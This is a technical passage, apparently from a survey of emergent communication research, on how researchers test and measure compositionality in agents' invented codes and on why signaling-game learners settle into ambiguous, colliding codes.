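| white cylinder | bbbb or bbbd | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| grey capsule | e or a | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| yellow ellipsoid | a or e | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A listener that always answered "different" would be right for 39 objects out of 40, a score of 0.975, which is higher than any in the first two columns. Choi and colleagues cite the last column as evidence that the actual listener wasn't doing this, because it would then have scored zero there. But a listener that always answered "same" would score 1.00 in the last column, so the columns have to be read together.

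The listener recognised the blue box in all ten trials of the last column, so its errors in the first column, about 12 in 400, must have come mostly from accepting other objects as blue boxes. Accepting one wrong object every time would produce ten errors. The cyan cylinder was an obvious candidate, since eight e's could also mean that object.

For the grey capsule, the same calculation gives about 36 errors, or between three and four wrong objects. If the speaker conveyed only the colour, the listener would accept all five grey objects, four of them wrongly, and the scores would be 0.90, 0.90 and 1.00. The results for the grey capsule and the yellow ellipsoid are barely better than this, and the two objects shared their messages. The blue box is thus good evidence that agents can recombine symbols for attributes they have found in images by themselves. The other four objects provide weaker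 evidence, and the grey capsule and the yellow ellipsoid provide almost none.

The code worked only slightly better for objects the agents had practised. In a separate test of all pairings, the listener was right on average 95.0 per cent of the time when the speaker saw a practised object and 93.1 per cent when it saw one of the five unseen ones. Some of the errors on unseen objects therefore come from ambiguity in the code as a whole, which would cause errors even for a pair of agents that recombined its symbols perfectly.

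### Unseen objects that resemble practised ones

Agents may also succeed on an unseen object because it resembles one they know. Lazaridou and colleagues varied this resemblance in their symbolic study, in which each everyday concept was a list of attributes. They trained the agents on 363 concepts and tested them on three kinds of new object. The first was a set of 100 real concepts, such as a mouse. The other two were invented "chimeras". The researchers made one kind by drawing attributes at random in proportion to how common they were in training, which might give a mouse-like animal with wheels. They made the other by drawing all attributes with equal probability, which might give a square, red, furry, metallic object.

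The listener chose among five candidates, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The table gives the accuracy for three limits on message length. The figures in brackets are the percentages of messages that the speaker had never used in training.

| | Up to 2 symbols | Up to 5 symbols | Up to 10 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| practised concepts | 92.0 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| new real concepts | 74.2 (1) | 76.8 (70) | 81.6 (98) |
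| chimeras, common attributes favoured | 39.3 (5) | 40.5 (88) | 47.0 (99) |
| chimeras, all attributes equally likely | 31.2 (3) | 32.2 (87) | 42.6 (100) |

When messages could have at most two symbols, the speaker described new concepts almost entirely with old messages, and the listener was still right 74.2 per cent of the time. If the speaker reuses its message for a rat to describe a mouse, the listener can easily pick out the mouse from among furniture and vehicles. When messages could have up to ten symbols, nearly all the messages were new, but accuracy was only about seven percentage points higher.

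Lazaridou and colleagues take the new messages as evidence of structure in the code, and the listener did understand many strings it had never received. But a new string can start the same way as a familiar one. In the ten-symbol code, for example, 32 per cent of mammals had messages that started with the same two symbols, and the listener may have needed only those two. It could rely less on familiar openings with chimeras, and it got fewer than half of them right.

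The image study by the same researchers doesn't seem to test unseen combinations. They appear to have split the 4,000 images between training and testing, rather than the 40 combinations of colour and shape, so the test images would have been new pictures of familiar combinations.

Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, compared two ways of choosing the test objects. In their main comparison, each object was a heart with one of eight horizontal positions, eight vertical positions and eight orientations. For each split, they marked half the values of each attribute and withheld for testing the 256 of 512 objects that had two or more marked values. They marked every second value in the first split and the first four values in the second.

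When the agents received the attributes as lists of zeros and ones, the choice of split made no difference. This is to be expected, because position 1 in such a list is no more similar to position 2 than to position 8, and renaming the values turns one split into the other.

When the agents saw images, the second split was much harder. In the first split, every unseen image has close neighbours among the training images, whereas in the second, the heart never appears in one quarter of the picture during training. All the agent pairs that Denamganaï and Walker examined for this comparison had reached at least 80 per cent accuracy in training. When choosing among 64 candidates on unseen objects, the pairs scored 38 per cent or more in the first split and less than that in the second.

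The speaker was at least partly responsible. In the second split, topographic similarity (the degree to which similar objects get similar messages) was clearly lower for unseen objects than for practised ones, but in the first split, it was nearly the same for both. The speaker's messages for hearts in the unfamiliar region no longer followed the code's pattern.

The first split may also be easier because an agent can treat an unseen heart like its nearest neighbour, which requires no recombination. Kaszyński's experiment suggests how far this can go. The listener receives messages about two balls and has to say which is more elastic and which has higher friction. A listener that guesses gets both right about one time in four.

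In one version, each message was a single symbol from a vocabulary of 25, so there were no parts to recombine. The agents still got both comparisons right for 71.2 per cent of unseen combinations. Presumably the speaker used the symbol for a similar ball, which is good enough for most comparisons. With two symbols from a vocabulary of five, the average was 79.3 per cent in training runs that produced a mostly positional code and 75.9 per cent in the others. This difference is statistically significant but small compared with the 71.2 per cent that agents achieved using single symbols. A score on unseen combinations is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from agents that cannot recombine anything.

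### Other routes to the right answer

Even exact success on the red square has other possible explanations. One is elimination, in which the agents match the one spare message to the one missing object. The previous section described this for a holistic code, but a pair with a positional code could do the same.

Withholding more objects makes this explanation less plausible. If the red square, the blue triangle and the green circle are all missing, the three spare messages can be assigned to them in six ways. Agents that matched them at random would get all three right one time in six. With five missing objects and five spare messages, as with Kaszyński's 25 combinations and a channel of exactly 25 messages, the chance falls to one in 120.

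Choi and colleagues describe a subtler kind of elimination. An agent that knows the red circle, the blue square and the green triangle could describe its first blue circle as "blue, not square, not triangle". A partner with the same experience would understand, and the pair would pass the test. Choi and colleagues consider it debatable whether this description is as compositional as "blue circle". It combines reusable parts, but it works only while both agents know the same short list of shapes. If they later learned about stars, the same message could mean either a blue circle or a blue star.

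Another limitation is that each round has a single target. Denamganaï (2026) argues that such a game can never test whether a message means "blue" or "blue circle". If the target is a blue circle and the distractors are red and green, both meanings lead the listener to the same choice. Denamganaï makes this argument in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a paper about systems that describe the internal activity of language models in English.

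This is slightly too strong, because the experimenter could add a blue square to the candidates, and the listener could not identify the target from a message that meant only "blue". But the argument does hold for the parts of a message, such as B in first place in the positional code. As long as every round has exactly one correct object, the agents never need to express "blue" by itself. They would need to if the listener had to pick several targets at once, such as all the blue objects in a set.

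## Measuring how compositional a code is

Agents can pass a test on unseen combinations in several ways without recombining symbols, so researchers also examine the code itself. They list every object with the speaker's message for it and compute a score from the list, usually without involving the listener.

Researchers have proposed more than a dozen such scores, which often disagree because each measures a different kind of structure. Scoring the same small codes by hand shows where the scores differ. The table gives the messages for the nine objects in the four codes described earlier. In the free-order code, the speaker uses both orders equally often.

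| | Positional | Free-order | Holistic | Entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | AA | AD or DA | BC | AA |
| red square | AB | AE or EA | CC | CB |
| red triangle | AC | AF or FA | AB | BC |
| blue circle | BA | BD or DB | AA | BB |
| blue square | BB | BE or EB | CB | AC |
| blue triangle | BC | BF or FB | BA | CA |
| green circle | CA | CD or DC | CA | CC |
| green square | CB | CE or EC | AC | BA |
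| green triangle | CC | CF or FC | BB | AB |

### Topographic similarity

In a compositional code, the red circle and the red square should have similar messages because both messages contain the symbol for red. *Topographic similarity*, or topsim, measures how well this holds across the whole code. Bailey and colleagues trace the idea to a 2006 paper by Brighton and Kirby on the evolution of human language. For all pairs of objects i and j,

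topsim = ρ(distance between objects i and j, distance between messages i and j)

The distance between two objects is usually the number of attributes in which they differ, or a similar measure. The distance between two messages is usually the *edit distance*, the fewest symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the numbers in two lists and ignores their exact values. It is 1 if a greater distance between objects always comes with a greater distance between their messages, about 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if the relation is reversed.

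The nine objects form 36 pairs, half of which differ in one attribute and half in both. In the positional code, the number of edits between two messages equals the number of attributes in which their objects differ, so topsim is 1.

For any code that uses all nine two-symbol messages, the formula reduces to k/9 − 1, where k is the number of pairs of objects that share a colour or shape and whose messages also share a symbol in the same place. The positional code has k = 18, which gives a score of 1. The holistic code has k = 7, which gives a score of −0.22. Randomly shuffling the messages gives k = 9 on average, or a score of 0, so the holistic code is slightly worse than chance.

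In the entangled code, k is 0. The messages for two different objects share a symbol in the same place exactly when the objects differ in both colour and shape. Topsim is therefore −1, the lowest possible score, even though a simple rule generates every message. If the researcher described the objects by the sum and difference of their colour and shape numbers, the same messages would score 1.

The free-order code has a topsim of 0.44 if we record each object twice, once in each order. AD and DA both mean "red circle", but they are two edits apart, as far apart as the messages for a red circle and a blue square. If the speaker always put the colour first, topsim would be 1. Synonyms also lower topsim, because they make messages with the same meaning differ.

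Even a perfectly regular code can score below 1 when messages are longer. With three attributes, the messages ABC and BCA may describe objects that differ in all three, but they are only two edits apart, because deleting the A at the start and adding it at the end turns ABC into BCA. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* therefore reports topsim as a fraction of what a perfect code would score on the same objects. Without this comparison, it is hard to judge whether a topsim of 0.5 is low.

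### Entropy and mutual information

Most of the other measures ask how much part of a message reveals about the object. They rely on two quantities from information theory. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable something is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all the values x that X can take, and the result is in bits. Entropy is 0 if X always has the same value and highest if all values are equally common. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) compares the text of *King Lear* with a document of the same length that only repeats the words "king" and "lear". The entropy of the words is about 10.4 bits in the play and 1 bit in the other document.

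*Mutual information* measures how much less unpredictable X becomes once one knows Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X | Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, when Y is known.

In the holistic code, A, B and C each come first in three of the nine messages, so the entropy of the first symbol is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The three squares have the messages CC, CB and AC, so if the object is known to be a square, the first symbol is C two times out of three and the entropy falls to 0.92 bits. It is also 0.92 bits for triangles, but it stays at 1.58 for circles because their messages start with three different symbols. The average over the three shapes is 1.14 bits, so the mutual information between the first symbol and shape is 1.58 − 1.14 = 0.44 bits. The mutual information between the first symbol and colour is zero, because every colour has one message starting with each symbol.

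A random shuffle thus produced a symbol that carries some information about shape. This happens easily in such a small world, so disordered codes score well above zero on several measures.

### One attribute per position, or per symbol

Chaabouni and colleagues introduced two measures that each look for one particular kind of compositional code. *Positional disentanglement*, or posdis, is high if each position in the message carries information about only one attribute. For position j, let a₁ be the attribute about which the symbol sⱼ gives the most information, and a₂ the runner-up. Then

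posdis = average over positions of [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ)

The subtraction lowers the score of a position that mixes two attributes. Dividing by the entropy puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The average excludes positions where the symbol never changes.

In the positional code, the first symbol gives 1.58 bits about colour and none about shape, and the second gives 1.58 bits about shape and none about colour, so posdis is 1. In the holistic code, the first position scores (0.44 − 0)/1.58 = 0.28. The second symbol gives 0.67 bits about shape and 0.44 about colour, so its position scores 0.14, and posdis is the average, 0.21. The free-order code scores 0 because each position is as informative about colour as about shape. The entangled code also scores 0 because a single symbol gives no information about either.

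*Bag-of-symbols disentanglement*, or bosdis, ignores order. It replaces the symbol in position j with nⱼ, the number of times that symbol j occurs anywhere in the message:

bosdis = average over symbols of [I(nⱼ; a₁) − I(nⱼ; a₂)] / H(nⱼ)

The free-order code scores 1 because the number of A's in a message depends only on whether the object is red. In the positional code, the number of A's is as informative about whether the object is a circle as about whether it is red, so the subtraction gives a score of 0.

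The holistic code has a bosdis of 0.13, higher than the positional code's. By chance, none of the three messages for triangles contains a C, so the number of C's is a better clue to shape than to colour. A low bosdis therefore doesn't show that a code lacks structure, because the agents may only be reusing symbols in different positions, which is efficient. A code that uses A, B and C for colour in the first position and D, E and F for shape in the second would score 1 on topsim, posdis and bosdis, but it would need twice as many symbols.

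Chaabouni and colleagues also scored three small codes that they wrote by hand. Each code used three-symbol messages to describe inputs with two attributes of four values each.

| | Topsim | Posdis | Bosdis |
|---|---|---|---|
| two symbols for one attribute, one for the other | 0.82 | 1 | 0.42 |
| mostly ordered by position | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| one symbol per value, in varying positions | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1 |

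The last two codes have the same topsim but are organised differently. The first of the two scores below the maximum only because it spells the values of one attribute with two symbols, so changing that attribute sometimes changes one symbol and sometimes both. Chaabouni and colleagues consider this irrelevant to whether the code is compositional.

One weakness of posdis is that a position filled with random symbols lowers the average even if the others work perfectly. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) avoids this by finding the one position that best predicts each part of the meaning, then averaging the uncertainty that remains. *Residual entropy*, a measure by Resnick and colleagues that Bailey and colleagues describe, lets several positions jointly represent an attribute. It tries every way of dividing the positions among the attributes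 and keeps the best one. The miniature code with two symbols for one attribute would get a perfect score of 0.

### Pairing symbols with values

Another approach is to draw up a dictionary and check how well it fits. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, proposed *context independence*, which is high if each value has one symbol and that symbol has no other use. For each value c, let s be the symbol that most strongly indicates c. Then

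context independence = average over values of p(s | c) × p(c | s)

The first factor falls if the speaker uses several symbols for the value, and the second falls if the symbol also stands for something else. Bogin and colleagues estimated these probabilities with a method from machine translation. It starts by treating every symbol in a message as a possible match for any value of the object, then repeatedly gives more weight to the pairings that account for the most messages.

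The free-order code scores 1. In the positional code, the speaker always uses A for red, but A stands for "circle" just as often, so each value contributes 1 × ½ and the score is 0.5. The measure ignores position, so it treats A as ambiguous.

In Bogin and colleagues' grid world, a speaker told a listener how many blocks of which colour to collect. In one code, the symbol 7 always meant yellow and 6 always meant "one", so "one yellow" was 7 6. But the speaker used the single symbol 1 for "three grey" and the single symbol 9 for "three blue". This code scored 0.74. A speaker that sent random symbols scored at most 0.03, and one that gave each task a fixed but arbitrary message scored between 0.09 and 0.17. Bogin and colleagues warn against comparing scores between experiments that differ in the number of symbols or values.

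Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, make the dictionary explicit. They write the symbols on one side and the values on the other, and connect each symbol to each value with a weight, which is the number of times the symbol appeared in a message about that value. An algorithm then picks the set of pairings with the highest total weight, using each symbol and each value at most once. The score is

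total weight of the chosen pairings / Σ max(symbols in the message, values in the description)

where the sum runs over all messages. If a repeated symbol counts once per message, the free-order code scores 18/18 = 1. The positional code has only three symbols for six values, so half the values go without a partner and the score is 9/18 = 0.5. The holistic code is barely lower at 8/18, or 0.44. Treating "A in first place" and "A in second place" as different symbols would raise the positional code to 1 and the holistic code only to 0.56. For small positional codes, this choice matters more than the difference between order and disorder.

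Concept best matching has the advantage of producing a dictionary that researchers can read, showing which symbol goes with which value. In one of Carmeli and colleagues' experiments, the speaker had to describe sets of objects that shared one of 17 values, such as yellow. The speaker used 11 symbols, and the algorithm matched ten of them to a value each, which left seven values without a symbol of their own.

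The results also differed sharply from topsim. In a game with 50 values, the agents described one value at a time in one setting and combined up to four in another. The table shows one code from each setting.

| | Accuracy in the game | Topsim | Concept best matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| one value at a time | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| up to four values | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The code for up to four values scores higher on topsim, although most of its symbols had no clear meaning. But topsim is not much use for the other code, because a message about a single value has no parts to share with other messages.

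Carmeli and colleagues also compute *adjusted mutual information*, which measures how well whole messages match whole descriptions, corrected for chance. It does not measure whether parts of a message correspond to parts of a description, so shuffling the messages of a positional code among the objects would leave the score unchanged. Some researchers report several of these measures together. For example, *CtD* (2026) reports adjusted mutual information, posdis, bosdis and concept best matching.

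### Rebuilding the messages from parts

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, starts from the definition of compositionality instead. If a code is compositional, one should be able to give each value a piece of message and then produce every full message by combining the pieces. Few real codes allow this exactly, so Andreas looks for the pieces that come closest and measures the remaining error. This is the *tree reconstruction error*:

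TRE = average over objects of δ(S(o), e(colour) ∗ e(shape))

S(o) is the speaker's message, e(colour) and e(shape) are the pieces for the object's two values, and ∗ is the rule for combining them. δ measures how far the combined pieces are from the real message. The researcher chooses ∗ and δ, and a computer searches for the pieces that make the average distance as small as possible. As with residual entropy, a lower TRE means a more compositional code.

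Suppose ∗ places one piece after the other, with the same attribute first in every message, and δ counts wrong symbols. The positional code has an error of 0. For the holistic code, the best choice is to put shape first, with C for squares and B for triangles, and colour second, with C for red and A for blue. This gets 10 of the 18 symbols right, whichever symbols stand for circles and green objects, so the average error is 8/9, or about 0.89 symbols per message. The entangled code has an average error of 1.33.

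The free-order code has an error of 1, higher than the holistic code's, because the rule δ fixes an order and half the messages use the other one. If δ ignored order, the error would be 0. So TRE can detect many kinds of compositional code, but only if the researcher has chosen a δ that fits the code.

Andreas proves that if the rule is unrestricted, then for any code some rule reproduces every message without error, as long as each object has its own description. TRE would then be as easy to satisfy as the formal definition of compositionality. In an experiment with agents, Andreas therefore allowed the rule to move symbols to other positions but not to replace them with different ones.

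Andreas also proves a link between TRE and topsim. Under mild conditions on δ, if every message is within ε of its reconstruction, the distance between two messages is at most the distance between the two descriptions plus 2ε. So in a code with low TRE, similar objects must have similar messages. This doesn't guarantee a high topsim, because very different objects may also have similar messages.

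To check the measure against human judgement, Andreas applied it to English. He used a standard method to turn words and two-word phrases into lists of numbers based on their use in newspapers, with addition as the combination rule. Phrases such as "application form" and "polo shirt" had the smallest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the largest. Across a set of noun compounds, the correlation between the errors and people's ratings of compositionality was −0.34. This is negative, as expected, but fairly weak, which may be partly due to the lists of numbers rather than TRE.

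### Measuring variation separately

Natural languages have synonyms, homonyms and often a flexible word order, all of which lower topsim or posdis. Conklin and Smith (2023), in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, conclude that these scores measure how regular a code is, not whether it is compositional. They propose measuring each kind of variation directly, on a scale from 0 (no variation) to 1.

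*Synonymy* is high if a value such as red can have many symbols:

synonymy(value) = H(symbol | value) / log(number of symbols)

*Homonymy* is high if a symbol can have many values:

homonymy(symbol) = H(value | symbol) / log(number of values)

In both cases one calculates the entropy separately for each position, keeps the lowest result and then averages over all values or symbols. *Word-order freedom* reverses these steps. For each attribute, one first averages the entropy of the symbols over all its values, position by position, and only then takes the lowest position:

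freedom(attribute) = lowest average H(symbol | value) / log(number of symbols)

If colour always comes first, the first symbol can be predicted from the colour, and freedom is 0. If colour can come anywhere, knowing it makes no position more predictable than the others. A fourth measure, *entanglement*, is high if two attributes affect the same positions to the same degree.

The positional code scores 0 on synonymy, homonymy and freedom, while the holistic code scores 0.65 on all three. Conklin and Smith built a random code for a much larger world, with 25 values for each of three attributes, and it scored 0.99 on each measure. Their perfectly regular code for the same world scored 0 on synonymy and freedom and 0.12 on homonymy, but only 0.62 on topsim.

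The measures don't separate the types of variation as cleanly as their names suggest. The free-order code has no synonyms, since A is the only symbol for red. But its synonymy is 0.69, because synonymy is calculated one position at a time, and a red object may have A, D, E or F in first position. Its freedom is also 0.69. The two formulas differ only in whether the averaging comes before or after choosing the best position, so the two values tend to rise and fall together. In the codes that Conklin and Smith's networks developed, average synonymy and average freedom differed by at most 0.03 at every network size.

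A high score also doesn't distinguish a compositional code with a lot of variation from a disordered one. Conklin and Smith use success on new meanings to tell them apart, so their measures alone can't be used to test whether such success requires a compositional code.

The measures still usefully supplement topsim. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) used them in *Shaping Shared Languages*, in a game where people and language models gradually reshaped a made-up vocabulary for 27 objects. Participants could form labels as they liked, so topsim alone could have missed structure in labels with a flexible order. The vocabularies that developed between language models varied less than those that developed between people.

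### Negation, merged attributes and images

Nearly all these measures assume that each part of a message names a value, but words such as "not" don't name one. Korbak and colleagues tested the measures on codes they had built themselves and found that most treated non-trivial compositionality, in which one part changes the meaning of another, as a lack of compositionality. According to Bailey and colleagues, context independence fell when a code used negation, and topsim fell when the meaning of a symbol depended somewhat on its context. TRE was the only measure that classified all the codes correctly on its own, though topsim, posdis and bosdis did so together.

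Computing TRE, however, requires knowing how the parts of each description fit together. Bailey and colleagues point out that for a red ball on a brown table, one has to specify that "red" goes with "ball" and that the ball is on the table, not the other way round. This is trivial for descriptions of only colour and shape. Mu and Goodman extended the idea by training separate small networks to combine messages in the way that "and", "or" and "not" combine meanings. The better these networks predict the speaker's messages, the more compositional the code. This method can detect negation, but only if the researcher already suspects that the code contains it.

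Another difficulty is that one symbol can carry two attributes at once, as the ending of "walks" marks both the present tense and a singular subject. A code with such symbols might look entangled to ordinary topsim, though anyone could learn its symbols one by one. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) proposes a variant of topsim for this case. It merges each pair of attributes in turn into a single attribute, recomputes topsim and keeps the highest score.

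Compositionality is hardest to measure when agents describe an attribute that the researcher has not listed, because posdis, bosdis, context independence and concept best matching all need a complete list. For example, if agents that see images describe an object's location in the picture, but the list contains only colour and shape, even a perfectly positional code for location will look like noise.

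Topsim is more flexible because it needs only a distance between objects, not a list of their attributes. Bailey and colleagues found three studies that applied it to images without known attributes. All three used a vision network to turn each image into a list of numbers and measured the distance between those lists. But that distance depends on the features the vision network learned to represent, which may not be the ones the agents communicate about. Bailey and colleagues therefore suggest using the agents' own internal representations of the images. However, if a speaker hardly represents shape, two objects that differ only in shape would count as almost identical, so never mentioning shape would barely lower its score.

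### How far the measures agree

The hand-calculated scores show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| | Topsim | Posdis | Bosdis | Best matching | TRE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Free-order | 0.44 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Holistic | −0.22 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Entangled | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

The holistic code outscores the positional code on bosdis, and it outscores the free-order code on posdis and TRE. Topsim is the only measure that places both compositional codes clearly ahead of the other two, but the free-order code still gets less than half the maximum topsim score.

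The measures also disagree about the codes that networks develop. Chaabouni and colleagues computed three of the measures for every code from their experiments that had worked in training. The rank correlation was 0.08 between topsim and posdis, 0.31 between posdis and bosdis, and 0.38 between topsim and bosdis. Chaabouni and colleagues find it reassuring that all three correlations are statistically significant, since the measures are supposed to capture the same property. But with a correlation of 0.08, the code with the higher topsim is barely more likely than the other to have the higher posdis.

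Even the correlation of 0.38 may overstate how well topsim and bosdis agree. Chaabouni and colleagues found that both scores fall as channel capacity grows, although a good measure should describe the code's structure whatever the channel's capacity. Their codes came from channels of many capacities, so this shared trend alone would make the two scores correlate.

*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) used an algorithm to find recurring pieces of messages and match them to meanings. Each piece should have one meaning in a simple compositional code, but several in a holistic one. The pieces in the invented codes tended towards one meaning each, which suggests a fair degree of compositionality. However, the number of meanings per piece had no obvious correlation with topsim.

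### What researchers use and what the 2026 survey recommends

Bailey and colleagues counted how 35 studies assessed compositionality. Most used more than one method.

| Method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Success on unseen combinations | 26 |
| Topographic similarity | 26 |
| Inspecting the messages by eye | 20 |
| Any other measure | 12 |

A survey published in May 2026 recommends that the field settle on the two most common methods, topsim and success on unseen combinations. The main reason, according to the survey, is that only these two are known to have worked where nobody knows the attributes of the objects, and experiments will probably move towards such objects. A common standard would also make results easier to compare.

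They acknowledge that topsim handles synonyms, homonyms and free word order badly, and propose a family of topsim measures that use different distances. For free word order, they suggest Jaccard similarity, the share of symbols that two messages have in common regardless of position. On the nine objects, this would raise the free-order code's score from 0.44 to 1. But it would lower the positional code's score from 1 to 0.50, because AB and BA would count as identical although one means "red square" and the other "blue circle".

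Researchers would therefore have to compute several versions of topsim and report them all. Reporting only the highest would give disordered codes more chances to score well by accident, so researchers would also need to score a random shuffle of the same messages on each version.

There is less reason to drop the other measures in experiments like those on red squares. Of the 26 studies that used topsim, 22 gave the speaker either attribute lists or images generated from known attributes. In those studies, posdis and bosdis need no extra data and, unlike topsim, can show whether the agents rely on position or on dedicated symbols.

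## When symbols collide or are swapped

A perfectly regular code can still be ambiguous. Suppose the speaker uses the positional code from the previous sections, except that B in first place stands for both blue and green. The listener then can't tell from the message which of the two colours is meant.

| | circle | square | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | AA | AB | AC |
| blue | BA | BB | BC |
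| green | BA | BB | BC |

The nine objects now share only six messages. A listener that receives BB has to guess between the blue square and the green square, and whichever it picks, it gets the other one wrong. At best, the speaker and listener get six of the nine objects right.

Posdis, the measure of whether each position carries a single attribute, is still 1 for this code. The first symbol gives 0.92 bits of information about colour and none about shape. Identifying the colour would take 1.58 bits, but posdis divides by the symbol's entropy, which has also fallen to 0.92. A speaker that named the colour and then always sent A would also score 1, because posdis leaves out positions where the symbol never changes. Topsim does reflect the loss, falling from 1 to 0.72, but it is still far above the 0.44 of the free-order code, which distinguishes all nine objects.

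### Collisions between messages and between values

Two objects *collide* when the speaker sends the same message for both, so that S(o) = S(o′). Two values collide when the same symbol in the same position stands for both. One collision between values usually causes several between objects. In the table above, blue and green collide, so three pairs of objects do too, one for each shape.

Two combinations can also get the same message even when their colours and shapes all have different expressions. Choi and colleagues trained one pair of agents on all 40 of their colour-shape combinations. These agents used five b's for a box and four for a cylinder, then added three symbols for blue or four for cyan. Blue boxes and cyan cylinders therefore got the same eight-symbol string, and nothing in it marked where the shape ended and the colour began.

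*From Signals to Structure* measures the problem with a *collision rate*, the share of objects whose message also serves for some other object:

collision rate = |{o : c(o) = c(o′) for some o′ ≠ o}| / |O|

|O| is the number of objects, and c(o) is the message that the speaker sends most often for object o near the end of the game. For the code above, the rate is 6/9, or 0.67.

Speakers with the same collision rate can leave their listeners with different error rates. If all objects are equally common and the listener has only the message, the highest possible accuracy is the number of different messages divided by the number of objects. A speaker that names only the colour and a speaker that sends AA for everything both have a collision rate of 1, but the first speaker's listener can get at most three objects right, and the second's only one. The collision rate also ignores all but the most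 frequent message for each object. If the speaker calls the green square BB in 60 per cent of rounds and CB in the rest, the formula counts it as colliding with the blue square, although CB would identify it.

### How learners get stuck

Game theorists call a code of this kind a *partial pooling equilibrium* if neither player can improve it alone. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, studied how often simple learners end up in one. The speaker has an urn for each state of the world, and each urn starts with one ball for each signal. The speaker draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends that signal. The listener has an urn for each signal and draws its act from the matching urn in the same way. After a success, each player puts its ball back and adds another of the same kind.

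With two states and two signals, the players always approached a perfect code. After a million rounds, 9.6 per cent of runs had failed to do so with three of each, 21.9 per cent with four, and 59.4 per cent with eight.

The failures with three states all had the same form. If the states are the three colours, A and C both come to mean red, which leaves only B for blue and green, and the pair succeeds two times out of three. The speaker can't improve this by using C for green, because the listener would answer "red". The listener can't improve it by answering "green" to C, because the speaker sends C only for red. To do better, both would have to change at the same time.

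Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that such codes can be permanent. Under this learning rule, the expected reward rises on average but may settle below the maximum. Learning can end in any arrangement where every state and signal has a use, provided that a state with several signals shares none of them with another state. One of their examples reaches only 80 per cent of the best possible success.

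Several changes make collisions rarer. In Barrett's simulations with four states, the failure rate fell from 18.5 per cent to 3 per cent with one spare signal and to 1.5 per cent with two. Removing a ball after each failure raised the share of successful four-state runs from 78 to 99 per cent, but with eight states the same penalty was too severe and made results worse. Unequal state frequencies made collisions more common. When one of three states came up 80 per cent of the time, none of 100 runs reached a perfect code, because merging the two rare states reduced success only slightly.

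A shared word can also disappear if another word is available to replace it. In *Stability and evolution of synonyms and homonyms in signaling game*, Lipowska and Lipowski (2022) started a population of 1,000 simulated agents with one word for two objects, so communication succeeded half the time. A second word that comes into occasional use for one of the objects succeeds almost every time, so it gains strength faster than the shared word and eventually replaces it. Synonyms both succeed every time, so they don't compete in this way, and they persisted under the same learning rule.

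Collisions in signaling games depend on the learning rule as well as the game, and some learners avoid them. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) studies players who keep a signal or act until it has failed a set number of times in a row, then switch to a random alternative. The paper proves that these players reach a perfect code in practically every game with equal numbers of states, signals and acts, and cites experiments in which people seem to learn this way. Shearer's *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* proves a similar result for a form of reinforcement learning in which players make a series of yes-or-no decisions.

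The failure rates do not apply to neural networks, which build messages from several symbols and share weights between objects. REINFORCE also makes a symbol less probable after a bad round, much as Barrett's penalty does. But networks often end up with ambiguous codes too, and *From Signals to Structure* reports that language-model agents rarely repaired early collisions when they had exactly as many messages as objects.

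### When a vague message is good enough

In Lazaridou and colleagues' study with everyday concepts, speakers limited to two symbols used only 31 different messages for the 363 practised concepts. A message covered almost twelve concepts on average, yet the listener picked the right concept 92 per cent of the time.

This is mostly because the listener chose among only five candidates, and the four distractors seldom included a concept with the same message as the target. If every message covered equally many concepts, a listener that guessed at random among the candidates that matched the message would be right about 94 per cent of the time. In a reconstruction game, the same 31 messages would limit accuracy to 8.5 per cent.

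Longer messages removed most of the collisions. The speaker used 293 different messages when allowed up to five symbols and 355 when allowed up to ten. At least 71 concepts must therefore have shared a message with another concept in the five-symbol code, and at most 16 in the ten-symbol code. But accuracy was 98.2 per cent with the five-symbol code and 98.5 per cent with the ten-symbol code, so the two earned almost the same reward.

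Lazaridou and colleagues suspect that ambiguity arises because good codes are hard to find by trial and error, while ambiguous ones are plentiful and work fairly well. In the nine-object world, for example, if each object gets one of nine messages at random, the chance that all nine objects get different messages is about one in a thousand. With 27 messages to choose from, the chance is 22 per cent. This may partly explain why agents do better with spare messages, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms had suggested for simpler learners.

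In the image study by the same researchers, the speaker used 1,068 different messages for 3,000 training images when there were 19 distractors, but only 13 when there was one. Accuracy was practically the same in both cases.

The choice of distractors also affects which concepts share a message. When Lazaridou and colleagues drew distractors at random, concepts that shared a message tended to be alike. In another version, they drew distractors that often appear in the same scenes as the target, such as a sheep or a cow for a goat, so agents that confused similar animals lost more rounds. The median similarity of concepts that shared a message (where 1 means identical attributes) fell from 0.26 to 0.15 in the two-symbol codes and from 0.43 to 0.17 in the five-symbol codes.

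Choi and colleagues had the same problem when their listener had to judge whether its object matched the speaker's. In early runs with randomly chosen pairs of objects, the agents named only the colour, and accuracy stalled between 90 and 92 per cent. The researchers point out that colour alone gives the right answer for 36 of the listener's 40 possible objects.

Always answering "different" would do even better if all pairs were equally likely, so the early training presumably contained more matching pairs than uniform sampling would produce.

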